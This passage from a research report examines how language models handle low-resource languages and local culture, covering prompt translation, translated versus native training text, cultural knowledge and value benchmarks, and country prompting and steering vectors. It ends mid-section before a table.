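Beibitkhan tried it on the 50 questions described earlier, in Kazakh and Mongolian. Qwen3 and DeepSeek V3.2, two Chinese models, gained 2.2 percentage points in Kazakh and 4.3 in Mongolian. The five models trained mostly on English lost about a point in each language, perhaps because they already did something similar internally. Aya Expanse rose from 15.7% to 20.0% in Kazakh, still too low to be useful, and often wrote in Kyrgyz, a related language, instead of Kazakh.

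The largest of these gains is only about a quarter of a point per answer on Beibitkhan's six-point scale. The answers also became much shorter. In Mongolian they fell from an average of 143 words to 86, so the herder might get slightly more accurate advice with less detail. Twenty of the questions were about Kazakh or Mongolian culture, but the results don't separate them from the rest, so going through English could have improved the answers about physics while making those about customs worse.

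*BertaQA* (Etxaniz, Azkune and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,756 trivia questions written in Basque. About half are about the Basque Country, such as which town a dance comes from, and the rest are general. Machine-translating the questions into English raised Llama 2's score by 17 points on the general questions but only 5 on those about the Basque Country. Llama 2 was weak in Basque and is now obsolete, but the result shows how a test of general knowledge can exaggerate the value of translation.

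With better models, translating prompts into English can lower accuracy. *CulturALL* (2026) reports 44.5% accuracy on practical tasks set in particular cultures, in 14 languages, with the original prompts and 36.4% with English translations. But *The Masked Advantage* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2026), which tested about 80 models on questions about local culture in 13 languages, found that English still worked better for many languages with less data. For Telugu and Nepali, a model with a 50% chance of answering correctly in the local language would have had about a 57% chance in English. For Chinese and French, the local language worked better.

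The likely explanation is that translation helps a model that reads the language badly and hinders one that reads it well. Four commercial models in the same study, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered most local questions better in the local language. Native speakers had also checked the English questions and discarded bad translations, but nobody checks the translation when a herder asks a question. If she asks about her elder brother, for example, the translation may drop "elder".

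### Training on translated text

Developers can also translate the training material into the language. This gives the model far more text than the language's speakers have put online, and so more practice writing the language. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a collection of over a trillion tokens translated into 36 languages.

Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, compared translated and native text directly. They trained small models from scratch in Indonesian and Tamil, some on native text, some on machine-translated English, and some on translated text followed by a smaller amount of native text. They then gave all the models the same further training on translated examples of each task, and tested them on native ones. These are the results for the largest Indonesian model, as percentages:

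| Pretraining text | Judging sentiment | Judging whether one sentence follows from another | Detecting toxic posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0 | 37.1 | 41.0 |
| Translated (2.9 billion tokens) | 62.6 | 61.6 | 45.2 |
| Translated, then native (1 billion) | 63.7 | 61.4 | 48.3 |
| Native only (4.3 billion) | 63.7 | 56.6 | 54.7 |

Training on text translated from English worked as well as training on native Indonesian text for judging sentiment and better for judging inferences, but much worse for identifying toxic posts. This is probably because insults differ between languages and English pages contain few Indonesian ones. Adding a billion tokens of native text closed only about a third of the gap.

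The Tamil results support translation more strongly. Although the translation program was very poor, models trained on its output and then on 2.5 billion tokens of native text predicted native Tamil better than models trained on 5 billion native tokens alone. A developer who cares mainly about grammar and general tasks could reasonably conclude that translation halves the need for native text, which is the incentive that critics worry about. Velasco and Roque say that their work does not address the transfer of cultural knowledge, and toxicity is only an indirect test of that transfer.

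Translated text also sounds different from native text. According to *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026), simple programs can tell the two apart and identify the language a translation came from. Models that learn to follow instructions from translated examples develop a weaker preference for natural, idiomatic phrasing. Much of the web text in low-resource languages is machine-translated, so a developer who collects it may be training a model on translations without knowing it.

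### What native writing adds

Translated captions can leave out specifics, such as who is in a photograph. A model trained on them may describe Prince Abdullah bin Bandar, a member of the Saudi royal family, only as a man in traditional Arab clothing. Gao, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *MELLA*, trained image models on two kinds of caption. The first was long English descriptions written by another model and translated into eight languages. The second was the short text that website owners in those languages had attached to their own pictures. The languages, which include Czech, Korean and Thai, have plenty of text but are under-represented in existing image collections.

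The main measure was how often a model's description included keywords from the website's own caption. The Czech model scored 1.8% after training on translated captions, 17.7% after training on native ones and 15.6% after training on both. In Korean the figures were 0.7%, 6.9% and 5.1%. Thai was an exception, with 5.1% for translated captions and 2.2% for native ones. Models trained only on native captions lost the ability to write a full description, because most of those captions were just a few words long. Volunteers preferred the model trained on both kinds to the original model in seven of the eight languages. The exception was Russian, where they chose the original 69% of the time.

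These keyword scores are low, and the test pictures came from the same websites as the training pictures. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to translation, because the researchers instructed the model that wrote the English captions to describe only what was visible and not to identify anyone. The translations therefore could not have contained the prince's name. The experiment shows that a model needs captions that name people and ceremonies. An English caption by someone who recognised the prince might have worked as well, but such a caption is unlikely to exist for a village ceremony.

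In an earlier project, *NusaWrites*, Cahyawijaya, Lovenia and colleagues (2023) compared native writing with translations and Wikipedia. They paid speakers of Indonesian local languages to translate sentences from Indonesian and to write paragraphs of at least 100 words on set topics. English loan words made up about 0.1% of the paragraphs and 1% of the translations, compared with roughly 5% to 15% of the Minangkabau, Sundanese and Buginese Wikipedias. The paragraphs and translations also contained more everyday local words, such as *angkot* (a shared minibus), than Wikipedia did. The Buginese Wikipedia consisted largely of short articles that repeated the same phrases.

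Loan words are a crude measure of culture, because a Sundanese student who complains about her smartphone will use several and still be expressing her own view. The translations used at least as varied a vocabulary as the paragraphs written in Javanese and Sundanese. They came from Indonesian tweets and hotel reviews, whose writers live in the same country, so translations from English would probably have looked more foreign. The researchers also chose the topics, and the writers of the paragraphs might have picked others. The findings apply most clearly to Wikipedia, which developers often treat as native text although some editions contain very little that speakers composed.

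### Continued pretraining on native text

The Basque questions provide the best evidence that native text adds cultural knowledge. The researchers compared Llama 2 with Latxa, a version of it that had received further training on publicly available Basque text, mostly news. These are the percentages of correct answers for the largest models, where guessing gives 33%:

| | Basque culture | General knowledge |
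|---|---|---|
| Asked in English, before Basque training | 49.2 | 77.7 |
| Asked in English, after Basque training | 62.6 | 73.6 |
| Asked in Basque, before Basque training | 37.4 | 54.2 |
| Asked in Basque, after Basque training | 64.9 | 72.2 |

The gain of 13.5 points in English matters most, because better command of Basque can't explain it. The model had learned facts from Basque text that it could use in English, much as Zhang, Liao and Feng later found for Tibetan. Translating the questions into English with a separate program now cut the score on Basque culture by almost 19 points.

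The extra training also lowered scores on general knowledge questions in English, by 4 points for the largest model and 11 for the smallest. A developer can limit this loss by mixing English into the new data. *BYOL* (2026) describes a mixture for Chichewa, a language of Malawi and its neighbours, and for Māori, with equal amounts of native text, English text and English translated into the language. Two thirds of the mixture therefore originated in English. GPT-5 had also rewritten the native third to improve its quality. This may remove errors, but it could also remove phrasing that speakers want to keep, so speakers should compare samples from before and after the rewriting. The native text came from a public web collection, so Te Hiku's question about where OpenAI got its recordings also applies to this text.

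Training a model on more native text does not always give it more local knowledge. *The Masked Advantage* includes five models adapted to Greek, Polish, Persian or Arabic, all of which answered local questions better in their own language than in English. After the researchers adjusted for general command of the language, only the Greek and Polish models had a larger local advantage than ordinary models. The Persian and Arabic models had a slightly smaller one, so adaptation seems to have mainly improved their command of the language. The measure compares each model's performance in its own language with its performance in English, so a model can also appear to improve by getting worse at English.

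What the model learns depends on what people wrote. A model trained on Basque news will learn more about the politicians and festivals that journalists cover than about what grandparents tell children. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) describes a Slovene model whose developers widened their sources by scanning high-quality PDF documents that a web search would not have turned into usable text. For Susu or Maninka, transcripts of the radio archives could also widen the sources.

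### A separate model

Some governments and universities prefer to build their own models. Stanford HAI distinguishes regional models, which cover perhaps 10 to 20 low-resource languages, from models for a single language or culture. In both cases, the builders decide how much English goes into the training data and can give local material a much larger share than a company serving the whole world would.

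Some evidence suggests that who builds a model affects how well it answers cultural questions in the local language. In *The Masked Advantage*, models from the United Arab Emirates answered questions about Arab culture clearly better in Arabic than in English, while other models did slightly better in English. French and Chinese models had a similar advantage in their own languages. However, only two of the models came from the Emirates, and all three languages have abundant text.

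Builders may not need to train a model from scratch. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) finds that in Japanese, continued pretraining is about as cost-efficient as training from scratch, even for cultural understanding. Starting with an English model therefore doesn't seem to cause a lasting cultural handicap that would make training from scratch a better use of money. The researchers chose Japanese because no other language has as many adapted models and cultural tests to compare, so the result may not hold for smaller languages.

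Most low-resource languages have too little text to train a model from scratch on native text alone. A model that Zhang, Liao and Feng trained on English text barely beat guessing, even though it had 500 times as much text as XLM-R's collection contained in Sundanese.

Regional models address the shortage by pooling languages, but the largest language can then dominate the others, as English does elsewhere. A model for Indonesia would learn mostly from Indonesian, and might give a Sundanese speaker Jakarta's view of the world. Pooling also does not always improve performance in the smaller languages. Cahyawijaya and colleagues found that models trained on Indonesian mostly did no better than much simpler statistical methods in local languages, except in close relatives of Indonesian such as Betawi and Minangkabau. Those models were small and date from 2023 or earlier, so newer ones may do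 better.

A developer with a modest budget should therefore probably start from a strong existing model and use translation to cover general subjects. Velasco and Roque similarly recommend translating labelled examples for tasks like sentiment analysis and paying native speakers to provide them for tasks like detecting toxic posts. The same division could apply to raw text. Speakers' time is better spent recording how people talk, argue and raise animals than writing Sundanese articles on general subjects such as photosynthesis.

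## Testing whether answers fit the community's culture

A model trained in Sundanese may still give answers that don't fit Sundanese life. Researchers mostly use two kinds of test to check this. Knowledge tests cover everyday facts, such as what people eat on their birthdays. Value tests compare a model's answers to opinion questions with people's answers in a population survey. Both show that models fit some cultures much better than others, but they include few low-resource communities, and their scores are easy to misread.

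### Questions about everyday life

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) is designed to test things that people know but seldom write down. At least two native speakers from each of 16 countries or regions wrote questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work. The team removed duplicates and questions that made sense in only one country, and native speakers translated the remaining 500. The test covers 13 languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Assamese, Azerbaijani and Sundanese. Five people from each place then answered every question, each giving up to three answers. A model's short answer counts as correct if it matches any of theirs.

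BLEnD also has a multiple-choice version in English. The correct option is the most common local answer, and the wrong ones are answers that people gave in other countries. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example: "What sports do men like to watch the most in Ireland?" The options are baseball, basketball, cricket and football, and the correct answer is football.

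The INCLUDE test contains about 197,000 multiple-choice questions from local exams in 44 languages, such as school tests and professional licences. Examiners wrote the questions for people in their own country, so they aren't translations. But they mostly cover what schools and officials think people should know, and probably leave out things like which chant makes a ewe accept her lamb. CulturalBench has 1,227 questions in English about 45 regions, and five people checked each question. It tests whether a model knows about a culture, but not whether the model can use that knowledge when asked in the local language.

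### Scores in low-resource languages

In 2024, Myung and colleagues tested 16 models, which averaged 79% on questions about the United States and 12% on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic. GPT-4, the best of them, invented a famous Azerbaijani basketball player and repeatedly answered questions about food in West Java with *seblak*, a well-known local dish. Nearly half of the wrong answers about Ethiopia that the team examined were stereotypes.

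*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 33 language-place pairs for a competition. The table shows some of the new short-answer scores as percentages, with French for comparison.

| Questions about | GPT-4.1, asked in the local language | GPT-4.1, asked in English | Best ranked entry, asked in the local language |
|---|---|---|---|
| France (French) | 78.6 | 67.4 | 75.2 |
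| Basque Country (Basque) | 46.0 | 53.6 | 56.4 |
| Ireland (Irish) | 41.0 | 60.0 | 54.8 |
| Sri Lanka (Tamil) | 38.6 | 47.4 | 43.2 |
| Morocco (Arabic) | 31.2 | 43.4 | 36.4 |

On the original questions, GPT-4.1 scored 35.4% in Amharic and 32.4% in Hausa. It did better in English than in Amharic or Assamese, but it scored 68.4% in Azerbaijani, compared with 61.8% in English. In 2024, models had done better on questions about Azerbaijan when asked in English, so which language gets the higher score can change as models improve.

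GPT-4.1 dates from early 2025, and the best models of late 2026 would probably score higher. But a newer model doesn't guarantee a higher score. The top-ranked entry combined GPT-5.2 with a search through documents about each region, and it averaged 59.5% on the new questions, the same as GPT-4.1 on its own.

That entry also scored 97.8% in Amharic on the original questions, where most other teams scored 51% or less. Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that some companies had trained their models on BLEnD, which has been public since 2024. The documents the system searched might also have included the published answers. Either way, a developer should be suspicious of a very high score on the original questions and rely on the new questions instead. Those will stay useful only until models learn them too.

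More recent models still do poorly on questions that are hard for outsiders. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,064 questions that native speakers wrote from local sources in 11 languages. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 67.9% correctly and GPT-5.5 55.1%. Claude Opus 4.7 answered only 39.5% correctly but declined to answer 38.8%, so it gave wrong answers half as often as GPT-5.5. Someone who cannot check the answers might prefer a model that makes fewer errors, even if it answers fewer questions. The scores are low partly because the team reconsidered questions that three existing models answered easily. Gemini 3.1 Pro also graded the answers, which may have affected the results. None of the 11 languages is low-resource, so even harder questions about, say, Hausa life still need to be written.

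### What the format does to the score

The same model can appear to know much more about a culture when the test is multiple choice. Asked in English about Ireland, GPT-4.1 scored 60% when it had to write an answer and 91% when it could choose one. For Morocco, the figures were 43% and 85%. The multiple-choice version leaves out questions on which local people gave no typical answer, but most of the difference probably comes from having options to choose from.

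The question about Irish sport shows why. Its wrong answers come from other countries, so a model can answer correctly by knowing that baseball is American. The options don't include hurling, which would be far more tempting to anyone who knows a little about Ireland. "Football" in Ireland can also mean Gaelic football, but a model that interpreted the word only as soccer would still get the question right.

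CulturalBench turns each four-option question into four true-or-false questions, and a model must get all four right. GPT-4o, the best of the models tested on it in 2024, did so 61.5% of the time, while people did so more than 90% of the time. Bagheri Nezhad cites research in which open questions led to different conclusions from multiple-choice ones, because open questions let a model express partial knowledge or give another acceptable answer.

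Short-answer tests, by contrast, can mark acceptable answers wrong. The competition's scoring program adjusted for word endings and accents, then looked for an exact match. One team had people check its Persian answers, and the human scores were 18 percentage points higher than the program's. In an example from Al Ghussin and colleagues, a model was asked for a popular snack at an Azerbaijani amusement park and wrote a full sentence about *pakhlava*, a sweet pastry. The answer was plausible but likely to fail because of its length.

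Ousidhoum and colleagues chose exact matching because a program that accepted similar meanings might treat a croissant and a slice of cake as the same breakfast. But exact matching makes more errors in some languages than in others. Irish changes the beginnings of words as well as the endings, so a scoring program may miss more correct answers in Irish than in English. This could explain some of the 19-point gap between the two languages. A developer can check by asking a few speakers to mark a hundred answers by hand.

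### Measuring distance from a survey

Tests of a model's values need a record of what people think, and most use the World Values Survey. In its latest round, between 2017 and 2023, interviewers asked representative samples of adults in 66 countries about subjects such as religion, family, work and government.

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 of these questions to four models. For a question whose *k* answers have a natural order, the distance between the model and the population is

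distance = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ |*i* − *m*| / (*k* − 1)

where *p*ᵢ is the share of people who chose answer *i* and *m* is the model's answer. It is the average number of steps between the model's answer and a person's, divided by the largest number possible. Zero means that everybody agrees with the model.

In an invented example, 60% of a country's people say religion is very important to them, 20% rather important, 10% not very important and 10% not at all important. Asked in English, a model answers "not very important". That is two steps from the largest group and one step from two of the smaller ones, an average of 1.5 steps across the population. Dividing by 3, the largest possible number of steps, gives a distance of 0.50. If the model answers "rather important" when asked in the country's language, the distance is 0.30, which is 0.20 closer.

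Even the best single answer here, "very important", has a distance of 0.23 because the people disagree. A model that gives one answer can't match a divided population, so a distance of 0.3 isn't as bad as it seems. Changes in the distance are more informative than its size.

The question format matters here too. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models can answer differently when forced to pick from a list than when they write freely, and that small changes in wording can alter their choice.

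### Whether better language brings closer values

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested whether models that handle a language better also come closer to its speakers' values. They compared three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 with three successive OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, all six now out of date, in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese.

Without naming a country, the researchers asked each model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic. They didn't ask for the model's own opinion because models tend to agree with whatever the question suggests. For each topic, they calculated the share of imagined people in favour, then correlated these shares with the real ones from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart.

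In all four languages, the Gemma models that were better at the language also came closer to its speakers' values. For OpenAI's models, this was true only in English. Their results showed no clear relationship in Danish or Portuguese, and in Dutch the more capable models fitted worse. These trends are tentative because each family had only three models. When answering in Dutch, five of the six models were closer to American values than to Dutch ones. Three leaned the same way in Danish, and none did in Portuguese.

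A model's consistency predicted its fit better than its language ability did. Many of the models' profiles changed a good deal when the researchers reworded the prompt. The profiles' correlation with real populations never rose much above 0.4, whereas most pairs of countries in the study had correlations between 0.7 and 0.95. The two sets of correlations use slightly different formulas, but they suggest that American survey results would have predicted Danish opinion better than any of these models did in Danish. Much of the poor fit therefore looks like noise rather than a sign that the models absorbed another culture's outlook.

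Wedgwood and colleagues provide a more recent check, with seven languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The table compares each model's distance from the speakers of a language when it answered in English and in their language.

| Model | Distance when asked in English | Distance when asked in the speakers' language | How far the answers moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.337 | 0.341 | 0.137 |
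| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.309 | 0.319 | 0.105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.359 | 0.348 | 0.128 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.311 | 0.345 | 0.128 |

Changing the language altered the answers but hardly brought them closer to what speakers think, and Qwen's answers moved further away. Naming the country in the prompt usually worked better. *Clash of Languages* (2026) reported a similar result for political topics in 16 languages. The position that models treated as neutral depended on the language, but it was not significantly related to the values of that language's speakers on any of the 11 topics. Sixteen languages are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

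These results support the critics' view that a model can be fluent in a language without reflecting the community's outlook. They don't show that a model should change its opinions when it changes language. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on this, and ask whether speaking a language implies anything about a person's values.

### Values and the amount of text online

Unlike the studies above, *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2024) includes languages with very little text. The researchers tested GPT-4o on 21 country-language pairs, including Hausa in Nigeria, Amharic in Ethiopia and Shona in Zimbabwe. They asked it 94 survey questions in each language and told it to answer as a citizen of the country.

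A model's answer counted as an error if it differed from the population's average by at least half of that average. For example, Kenyans interviewed in Swahili averaged 8 out of 10 when asked whether having children is a duty to society, so a model's answer of 4 would count as an error because it is off by exactly half.

The error rate was more than five times as high in the languages with the least text as in those with the most. The number of websites in a language, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 44% of the variation in GPT-4o's error rates and 72% of the variation in those of GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier model. The gap between low- and high-resource languages narrowed by about 10 percentage points from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o, partly because GPT-4o did worse in some high-resource languages, especially American English.

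The definition of an error may exaggerate the link. The World Values Survey asks how justifiable things such as divorce are, from 1 for never to 10 for always. A model can answer 5 without penalty if people average 8, but an answer of 3 is already an error if they average 2. This leaves a model almost no room for error in a conservative country where most people answer 1 or 2. Several of the low-resource languages in the study come from such countries, and ethical values were one of the three subjects on which models did noticeably worse in those languages.

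Countries with few websites can also differ from the United States in political freedom. Kazemi and colleagues point out that Freedom House rates Zimbabwe, Ethiopia and Tajikistan, which had some of the worst results, as "not free". People there may not write online what they tell an interviewer in private. If so, training a model on more Tajik web text would expose it to more of what is safe to publish, but might not bring its answers closer to what Tajiks think.

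An experiment can settle whether text in one language changes the values a model expresses in another, which a comparison across countries can't. Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova ran one in 2024. They turned questions from the World Values Survey into prompts in several languages and recorded how models completed them. They then trained the models further on text in different languages and from different sources, asked again, and traced the changes in values back to particular training examples. The study is also a chapter of Choenni's *Multilinguality and Multiculturalism* (2025).

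The models are obsolete, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with current ones. But this design tests the erosion argument more directly than any survey comparison, because the researchers control the language of the new text. A developer could do the same with Sundanese by asking a model value questions before and after adding English training data. If the answers moved away from what Sundanese speakers say, transfer would be the likely cause.

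### Questions that began somewhere else

Many tests in low-resource languages are translations of English ones. The most common source is MMLU, a collection of exam questions on 57 subjects. Singh and colleagues translated it into 42 languages as Global MMLU. They also had people label a sample of 2,850 questions and found that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture. About 85% of the questions that required geographical knowledge were about North America or Europe.

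Most questions in a Mongolian translation of this test would therefore cover subjects that are the same everywhere, and most of the rest would be about the West. A model could lose all its information about Mongolia with almost no drop in its score. Bagheri Nezhad notes that model rankings may change when only the culturally sensitive questions are counted, but high scores on those questions still depend mainly on knowledge of Western culture.

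BLEnD avoids some of this, since its answers come from local people. But it excludes questions that apply to only one country, so that places can be compared on the same list, and this removes much of what is most distinctive about each place. For the 2026 extension, local teams mostly translated the existing questions, so Irish and Basque speakers were mostly answering questions that people elsewhere had chosen. The test can show whether a model correctly answers a question about what Basque schoolchildren eat, but not whether it could answer the questions Basque people would have chosen themselves.

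The survey behind the value tests has translation problems too. Kazemi and colleagues asked native speakers to compare its versions. The word used for "crime" in the Hausa version was closer to "terrorism". The English version said that children suffer when their mother works for pay, but the Vietnamese version said that they suffer when she spends too much time working. A Vietnamese respondent could agree with the Vietnamese statement and reject the English one. A model asked the English question may therefore appear to misjudge Vietnamese values only because it answered a different question.

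### Whose answers count

Both kinds of test usually treat a country as a community. This works reasonably well for Denmark but badly for New Zealand, where Māori are a minority. A model that matched the national average would mostly reflect the opinions of non-Māori New Zealanders. Some of the studies use language instead, but this has problems too. Rystrøm and colleagues' Portuguese prompts could have come from Brazil or Portugal, whose values differ. The researchers concluded that comparing whole nations may be too simple.

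Averages also hide disagreement within a community. Suppose half of a country's people answer 1 to a question and half answer 10. A model that answers 5 will look accurate under Kazemi and colleagues' measure, although nobody in the country holds that view. Rystrøm's and Wedgwood's teams used different methods to compare the whole spread of answers, which is better but still doesn't show which groups hold which views.

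Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026), in *LKValues*, show how a test can leave out a minority even when local people help make it. Sri Lanka had no test of its own values in Sinhala, so they surveyed 205 people online in Sinhala, Tamil and English about 51 possible values and kept the 40 that more than half endorsed. A value that every Tamil speaker held but few others shared would have missed this cutoff, because Tamil speakers are a minority. The researchers chose a simple majority to avoid losing even more values on which groups differ. The resulting test is in Sinhala and English but not in Tamil.

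Their test is still an advance for Sinhala. Each of its 1,000 questions comes with two statements, and a model must decide whether one, both or neither is justifiable from a Sri Lankan point of view. The researchers found that even newer and larger models were unreliable, especially in Sinhala. But a high score would mean a model agrees with the majority, which a Tamil speaker might not consider an improvement.

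Knowledge tests depend on even fewer people. BLEnD usually had five per place, sometimes all from the same area. On average, about three of the five agreed on the most common answer to a question. In northern Nigeria, nearly two in five responses were "I don't know", so even local people found many of the questions unfamiliar. The short-answer version accepts any answer the five people gave, which is fairer to people with minority views than the multiple-choice version, where only the most common answer is correct. Neither version can include the view of someone like the daughter-in-law who disagrees with her husband's family, unless she is one of the five.

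### Communities without a test

Most low-resource communities have neither kind of test. BLEnD has no questions in Susu, Maninka or Pular, in Māori, or in any Indigenous language of the Americas or Australia. INCLUDE has none in any language of sub-Saharan Africa. The latest World Values Survey covered 66 countries but not Guinea, although Afrobarometer polls Guineans about politics and public services. A developer who built an assistant for Aissatou would have almost nothing to compare its answers with.

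National surveys rarely include enough speakers of a minority language to test whether a model's answers fit that community's culture. Kazemi and colleagues required at least 175 respondents per language. The survey they used covers Indonesia, but a sample of a few thousand Indonesians almost certainly contains no speakers of a language as small as Kalamang.

A basic knowledge test is feasible for a language like Susu. Each team in the BLEnD extension needed one person to lead it and at least five local people to answer the questions. A team in Guinea could ask the questions aloud, since many speakers don't read, and should let participants propose questions of their own. A test of values would need more people, because five can say what children usually eat but can't represent what a population thinks about divorce.

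N|uu may not have five fluent speakers who could take part. For a language with so few speakers, percentages would mean little, and only the speakers and their families could judge a model's answers.

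## Finding out whether cultural knowledge is missing or unused

Suppose the assistant's advice to the herder is to pen the ewe and lamb together, with no mention of the chant. The model may never have learned about the chant, or it may have learned about it but produced an answer suited to a sheep farmer in England. Adding missing knowledge requires new data, usually from the community, while a developer can bring out unused knowledge with much less work by changing the prompt or adjusting the model. Both problems produce the same unsatisfactory answer, so a developer can't tell from an ordinary test score which one to fix.

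A simple check is to repeat the question and name the country. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın et al., 2025) gives an example. Asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered "orange". Asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green", the usual colour there. The model had the fact but used it only when the question named Japan.

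### The same question with and without a country

Veselovsky and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 in English, French, Russian, Turkish and Bengali to find out how common this is. They used about 12,000 questions, each with two possible answers from different countries, one of them usually the United States. For example, the models had to choose whether rakı or whiskey was the most common alcoholic drink "around here", or which of two names or cities was more likely to be the user's own. The team asked the questions in English and in the relevant other language, with and without an opening sentence such as "I live in Turkey".

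They measured cultural localisation, which means giving the answer that fits the culture implied by the language or context of the question. Their main result is the gap between stated and implied context:

gap = local answers in English with the country named − local answers in the local language without it

Both terms are percentages of the questions. The gap was usually more than 10 points, and it reached 68 points for Aya-8B in Bengali, although Aya's developers built it for multilingual use. Larger models had smaller gaps. The gap was 35 points for the smaller Gemma 2 model and 22 for the larger one, and 37 points for the smaller Llama 3.1 model and 20 for the larger one.

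This measure changes the language and the context at once. A model that reads Bengali badly will show a large gap even if it always tries to give a Bangladeshi answer. A further test suggests that language isn't the whole explanation. Putting a single local word, such as "baklava" or "lira", in front of the question instead of naming the country shrank the gap sharply. One word can't teach a model Turkish, but it might help a model that hasn't understood the question to pick the option that sounds Turkish.

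The size of the gap also depends on the type of question. These are the percentages of local answers from the smaller Gemma 2 model:

| Type of question | Country not named | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| The user's city | 42.6 | 100.0 |
| The user's name | 60.7 | 90.9 |
| Food, traditions and laws | 55.7 | 78.6 |
| CulturalBench | 75.2 | 86.0 |

The sentence "I live in Turkey" nearly reveals the answer to the city question. Without it, the question has no right answer, because someone who writes in Turkish may live in Berlin. GPT-4o sensibly declined to answer 64% of the city questions and 32% of the name questions when it had no context. Naming the country added only 11 points on CulturalBench, whose questions are about customs. The headline gaps therefore overstate how much cultural knowledge these models had but failed to use.

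The test also couldn't detect much missing knowledge. An OpenAI model wrote the questions about food, traditions and laws, so they mostly cover things that language models already know. Choosing rakı over whiskey requires only a vague association between rakı and Turkey. The study included no endangered language. Even Bengali, which has the least text of the languages studied, has more than 200 million speakers. Many of them live in India, but the researchers counted only Bangladeshi answers as local. A newer test, *Location Not Found* (2026), covers 12 languages and 49 places, with questions about facts such as tax dates and mains voltage, but it also leaves out languages with extremely little text.

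### Separating weak language from unused knowledge

In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang and colleagues tried to remove the effect of weak language. They tested each model on questions about local culture and on neutral questions that need no local knowledge, in English and in the local language. They then calculated

knowledge gap = (*L* − *E* on local questions) − (*L* − *E* on neutral questions)

where *L* is the model's ability in the local language and *E* its ability in English. They estimated ability from the formula

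chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

which lets them compare sets of questions that are not equally hard.

For Telugu and Nepali, the languages with the least data in the study, the first bracket averaged −0.27 and the second −1.22, so the knowledge gap was 0.95. A model with a 50% chance of answering a neutral question correctly in one of these languages would have a 77% chance in English. For questions about local culture, the equivalent figure was the 57% mentioned earlier. English therefore helped much less with local culture than the models' general weakness in Telugu and Nepali would predict. The knowledge gap favoured the local language in 98% of model-language pairs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often recall local knowledge more easily in the local language, but that their poor command of the language hides this.

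Translation could explain part of the result. The neutral questions were first written in English and the cultural ones in the local language, so each set may be clearer in its original language. Native speakers checked the English translations of the cultural questions, which reduces this problem, but models may also have seen some of the original exam questions online. The result also excludes any model that scored 35% or less on any set, so it does not apply to languages that models can barely read.

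A developer who tests a single language can separate the likely causes more directly by asking each question in several ways:

| Result over many questions | Likely problem | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Right only when the question names the place | The model assumes another setting | Asking users where they live, or adjusting the model |
| With the place named, right in English but wrong in the local language | Weak command of the language | More text in the language, or translation |
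| Wrong in both languages, but right when given a passage with the answer | Knowledge that is missing or hard to recall | Native text, or a search through local documents |
| Wrong even with the passage | Poor reading, or a mistake in the answer key | Checks by speakers |

The questions in BLEnD, the test of everyday life described earlier, name the place they are about, so its low scores do not fit the top row. GPT-4.1 got two in five of the questions about Ireland wrong in English. Such errors are more likely to come from missing knowledge, or from good answers that were marked wrong because none of the local people gave them.

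### What naming the culture does to an answer

If the model already has the cultural knowledge, the obvious solution is to tell it where the user lives. Veselovsky and colleagues checked whether this has side effects. They gave models 24 open-ended writing tasks, such as a story about a boy and his kite, and collected 30 responses to each, with and without the user's country in the prompt. They then measured how similar the responses were, on a scale where 1 means identical.

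Naming the country made the responses more alike. Average similarity rose from 0.337 to 0.368 for the smaller Gemma 2 model and from 0.301 to 0.332 for the smaller Llama. For GPT-4o it rose only from 0.317 to 0.324, which could be chance. Any extra sentence might have this effect by giving the model something to write about, and the study included no irrelevant sentence for comparison.

The responses also became more stereotyped, according to pairwise comparisons by GPT-4o. For Gemma in Turkish, GPT-4o rated the response that named the country as more stereotyped in about 22% of comparisons and the other response in less than 1%. It found no difference in the rest. No Turkish readers took part, and a model with a stereotyped representation of Turkey may not detect a stereotype.

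If the result is right, naming the country in the prompt can replace one kind of loss with another. A Mongolian who asks for a bedtime story might get one set in an American suburb if the prompt doesn't mention Mongolia and one set in a yurt if it does, although half the country lives in Ulaanbaatar. Both stories leave out a large part of what Mongolians would write.

### Steering vectors

Researchers can also adjust the model while it is answering. A model processes text in layers, each of which produces a new representation of it. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to the representation in one layer to shift the model's answers. Veselovsky and colleagues computed theirs as

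*v* = average of *h* with the country named − average of *h* without it

where *h* is the representation of the last token of a prompt. They then replaced *h* with

*h* + α*v*

as the model wrote its answer. The number α sets the strength of the push, and they mostly used 2. If one of the numbers in *h* averages 0.7 when the prompt names Turkey and 0.2 when it doesn't, *v* is 0.5 in that position, and the model gets an extra 1.0 there.

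To find the right layer, they copied representations from one prompt into another and checked when the answer changed. In the smaller Gemma 2 model, copying had the strongest effect between layers 23 and 30. The same layers mattered whether the local context came from a named country or only from the language of the question.

With only two options, a vector could succeed by pushing the model away from the American answer. The team therefore repeated the test with five options from five countries, where guessing would give the local answer 20% of the time. They also tried a general vector, the average of the vectors for all the other countries. The table shows the percentage of local answers.

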